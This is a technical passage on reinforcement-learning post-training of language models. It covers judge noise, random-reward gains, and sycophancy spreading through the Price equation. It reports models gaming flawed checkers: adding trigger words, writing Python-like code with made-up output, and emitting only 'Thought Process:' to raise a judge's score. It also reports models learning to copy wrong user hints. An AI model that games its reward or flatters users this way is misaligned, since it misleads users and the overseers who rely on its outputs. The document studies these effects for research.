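
Noise adds to the reward variance but contributes nothing to the expected improvement.

The reliable share of the variance, Var(t)/Var(r), plays the part of heritability in the breeder's equation. Suppose an update gives each scored answer the weight 1 + β(r − r̄). The weighted average of the recorded scores is then higher than the plain average by S = β Var(r). If the judge scores the same answers again, the lucky ones lose their luck, and the expected gain is only

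$$R=\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(t)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\,S$$

This is R = h²S, where h² is the reliable share. The match is exact if the weights are linear in the reward and each scoring has independent errors that average zero for every answer. Developers can estimate Var(t) by scoring a set of answers twice and taking the covariance of the two scores.

The reliable share of reward variance can be low. Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct and the judge randomly gives the wrong verdict 20 percent of the time. The judge's errors raise the reward variance from 0.1875 to 0.2275, but only 0.0675 of that total, about 30 percent, is reliable. Averaging four independent verdicts per answer would raise the reliable share to 63 percent.

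The comparison with heritability is looser in two ways. Breeders count only the additive part of genetic variance, whereas the reliable share includes every repeatable difference between answers, even those that the model's shared parameters cannot separate. The reliable share also includes a judge's consistent mistakes, so if a judge always overrates long answers, training will favor them.

For pass-or-fail rewards, Rad and colleagues summarize a judge's random errors with Youden's index, J, which is its pass rate for correct answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones. In the example, J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and under the natural gradient the true success rate rises at 60 percent of its error-free speed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers this to about 54 percent, because the noise enlarges the standard deviation. In their analysis, training with a positive J reaches the same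 final accuracy as with a perfect judge, but later, while a negative J makes the policy worse. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming, the direction of change also reversed at J = 0.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors and finds that models often tolerate a lot of random noise. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40 percent of training questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, where J is still 0.4. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or a KL penalty, so the claim that they only delay improvement is too optimistic for many real runs.

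At J = 0, the judge in effect assigns rewards by coin toss. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that GRPO's advantages are then symmetric around zero. But the advantages are not small. For groups of eight answers, the paper's formula gives an average size of 0.93. Fewer than 1 percent of these groups have zero variance, so a random reward would look excellent by the advantage collapse rate.

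### Can random rewards improve a model?

Researchers have nevertheless reported large gains from random rewards in some experiments. Gupta and Joshi recount the best-known case, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave consistent gains, so *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that random rewards brought out memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes a similar view of Qwen3-8B, which improved when trained on incorrect rewards while Llama and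 OLMo models did not.

The paper that first reported the gains instead suggests they may come from PPO-style clipping, which allows larger absolute increases in probability for tokens that are already likely. Chen and colleagues calculate that this effect is too small to teach the model anything useful, and also report gains in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

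Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this by training two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in the next stage, which uses more math and other selected data. When trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 0.6 over the same number of runs. When trained on the later checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was identical for both, so it cannot explain the difference. Memorized test answers are also an unlikely cause, because the problems were newly generated arithmetic.

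The average effect of random rewards also varied across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 points. The largest gain was the average of eight runs that started at 13.5 percent accuracy, four of which ended between 59 and 77.5 percent.

Genetic drift would produce this kind of spread between runs, but it does not readily explain a large average gain. The expected improvement is zero for a small step, but a long run of finite steps with clipping and momentum can have an average effect that the first-order formula misses. Mao and colleagues suggest that such training may help a model use skills it already has, or may teach it a better way of producing answers. The cause remains disputed. A comparison run with random rewards is a sensible precaution when testing a new reward, especially with Qwen models on older math benchmarks.

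### Errors that the policy can learn

Consistent checker errors are more dangerous than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers and added deliberate flaws to the checker. One version passed any answer containing "Certainly", and another passed any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 percent with a correct checker, 64.3 percent with the "Certainly" version and 0.6 percent with the "python" version.

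With "Certainly", the models mostly kept their correct reasoning and added the word at the start, but with "python", they wrote Python-like code and then made up its output.

A policy with a separate logit for each answer would not collapse in this way. Every correct answer still earns 1, the highest possible reward, so under the replicator equation its share never falls. The collapse must come from shared parameters, which let training reinforce code-style answers as a group. If training can only make a whole style more or less common, the effect on true accuracy is proportional to the covariance between the style and the true reward, which equals the style's frequency times the average true advantage of its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the drop in accuracy followed this product, which is consistent with this explanation.

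Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases that usually accompanied wrong answers caused collapse, while common phrases that accompanied correct ones caused a plateau. Rare phrases linked to wrong answers tended to disappear, because the correctly rewarded answers seldom contained them.

The plateau occurs because nearly every answer passes once nearly every answer contains the trigger. The reward variance then disappears, and the reward no longer improves the policy's arithmetic. Using a correct checker on every tenth step restored most of the learning in these cases, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step.

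The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. A checker that passed near misses on both sides of the correct total caused a plateau. One that passed them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it trained the model to answer too high or too low.

Similar failures occur without planted flaws. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, phrases that introduce reasoning easily raised a language model judge's scores, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

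### Traits that spread with the reward

Training can also change behavior when the reward is correct. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026), Soubki, Tan and Cranmer study traits that spread because they occur in highly rewarded answers. They compare these traits to the side effects of Dmitry Belyaev's fox breeding, which began in 1959. Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

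Soubki and colleagues apply the Price equation to a model's answers. An answer's fitness, ω, is its probability after an update divided by its probability before, and s is its score for some trait. GRPO affects ω because its advantages determine which answers gain probability. For a trait of the text itself, such as agreeing with the user, the equation's transmission term is zero, leaving only the selection term, Cov(ω, s). They estimate this term by sampling answers from the model before an update and recalculating their probabilities afterward. They then compare the estimate with the trait's level in fresh samples.

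The first experiment used a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, small enough for exact calculation. During 2,000 GRPO updates, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with action quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only the correct option. In some runs, each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. Other runs had no suggestions. Every condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers to each question.

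To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints. They counted how often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested that option, and subtracted how often it chose the same option when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

When hints were right half the time, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. Two of three runs did so when hints were right 75 percent of the time, and two of three at 90 percent. The effect stayed near zero with less accurate hints or none, and the models trained without hints learned to answer 99 percent of the questions correctly. Averaged over the three runs in each condition, the final Price estimates were within 0.016 of the measured changes.

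Some runs may have gone wrong because copying the hint earns an average reward equal to the hints' accuracy, which is more than the model earns from its own arithmetic until that arithmetic becomes more accurate than the hints. Chance early in training may decide whether the model first learns to copy or to calculate. A model that copies every hint gives the same option in all eight answers, so every group has zero variance and GRPO can no longer correct the habit. This explanation is an inference, since the study does not report how many groups had zero variance.

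The third experiment tracked 15 features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on GSM8K. The features came from a sparse autoencoder at layer 12, which breaks the network's internal activity into separate features. Ten were correlated with reward at the start and five were not. Only later layers could change, so the same text always produced the same feature scores and the transmission part stayed at zero. For the ten correlated features, predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98. Most features stopped changing after three to five updates, while accuracy kept rising.

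Freezing the early layers is unrealistic, so an appendix repeats the test with all layers trainable. The transmission part was then, on average, 55 percent as large as the observed change for features that initially correlated positively with reward, but only 2 percent as large for those that initially correlated negatively. In one case, selection favored a feature, but its measured level fell because the model came to represent the same text differently.

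The close agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the Price equation holds by construction. The experiments mainly test whether a few hundred samples are enough to estimate its terms. Each estimate also requires the model after the update, so the method can account for changes between checkpoints but cannot forecast them. Forecasting needs an additional rule for how rewards change probabilities, such as the behavior equation in the Beam report. The language models were very small by current standards, with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters.

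The arithmetic test isn't a pure case of hitchhiking either, because following a correct hint directly earns the reward, while floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. The model learned a shortcut that worked in training but failed on the test with wrong hints. The table experiment shows more clearly that a trait can spread without affecting the reward.

### Removing an unwanted trait

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λs from the reward, though they did not test it. Under the natural gradient, the trait's average level T would then change at the rate

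$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

The trait stays level when the penalty λ equals Cov(r, s)/Var(s). For a yes-or-no trait, this ratio is the difference in average reward between answers with and without the trait. If flattering answers score 0.2 higher on average, a penalty of 0.2 stops flattery from spreading, and a larger one reduces it. When the penalty holds the trait level, the task reward rises at 1 − ρ² times its usual rate, where ρ is the correlation between reward and trait, so a correlation of 0.3 would slow the rise by 9 percent.

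The right penalty changes as the policy changes, so developers would need to keep measuring it. They would also need to start early, because once every answer to a prompt has the trait, all receive the same penalty and GRPO subtracts it out. The detector that measures the trait is itself a proxy, so training may favor flattery that the detector misses.

Developers can instead change the data so that the trait no longer predicts reward, as in the 25 percent condition of the arithmetic experiment. Hints in that condition were right a quarter of the time, no better than guessing among the four options, and the models did not learn to follow them. The same approach could work for other cues in a prompt, such as a user's stated opinion, if the cue is unrelated to the correct answer across the training set.

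Traits of the answers are harder to separate from reward because the policy writes the answers. If a reward model favors length, developers could retrain it on preference pairs in which the shorter answer is better half the time. Breaking the link between a trait and reward can also remove useful information. For example, training a model only on random hints doesn't teach it when to trust a user's suggestion.
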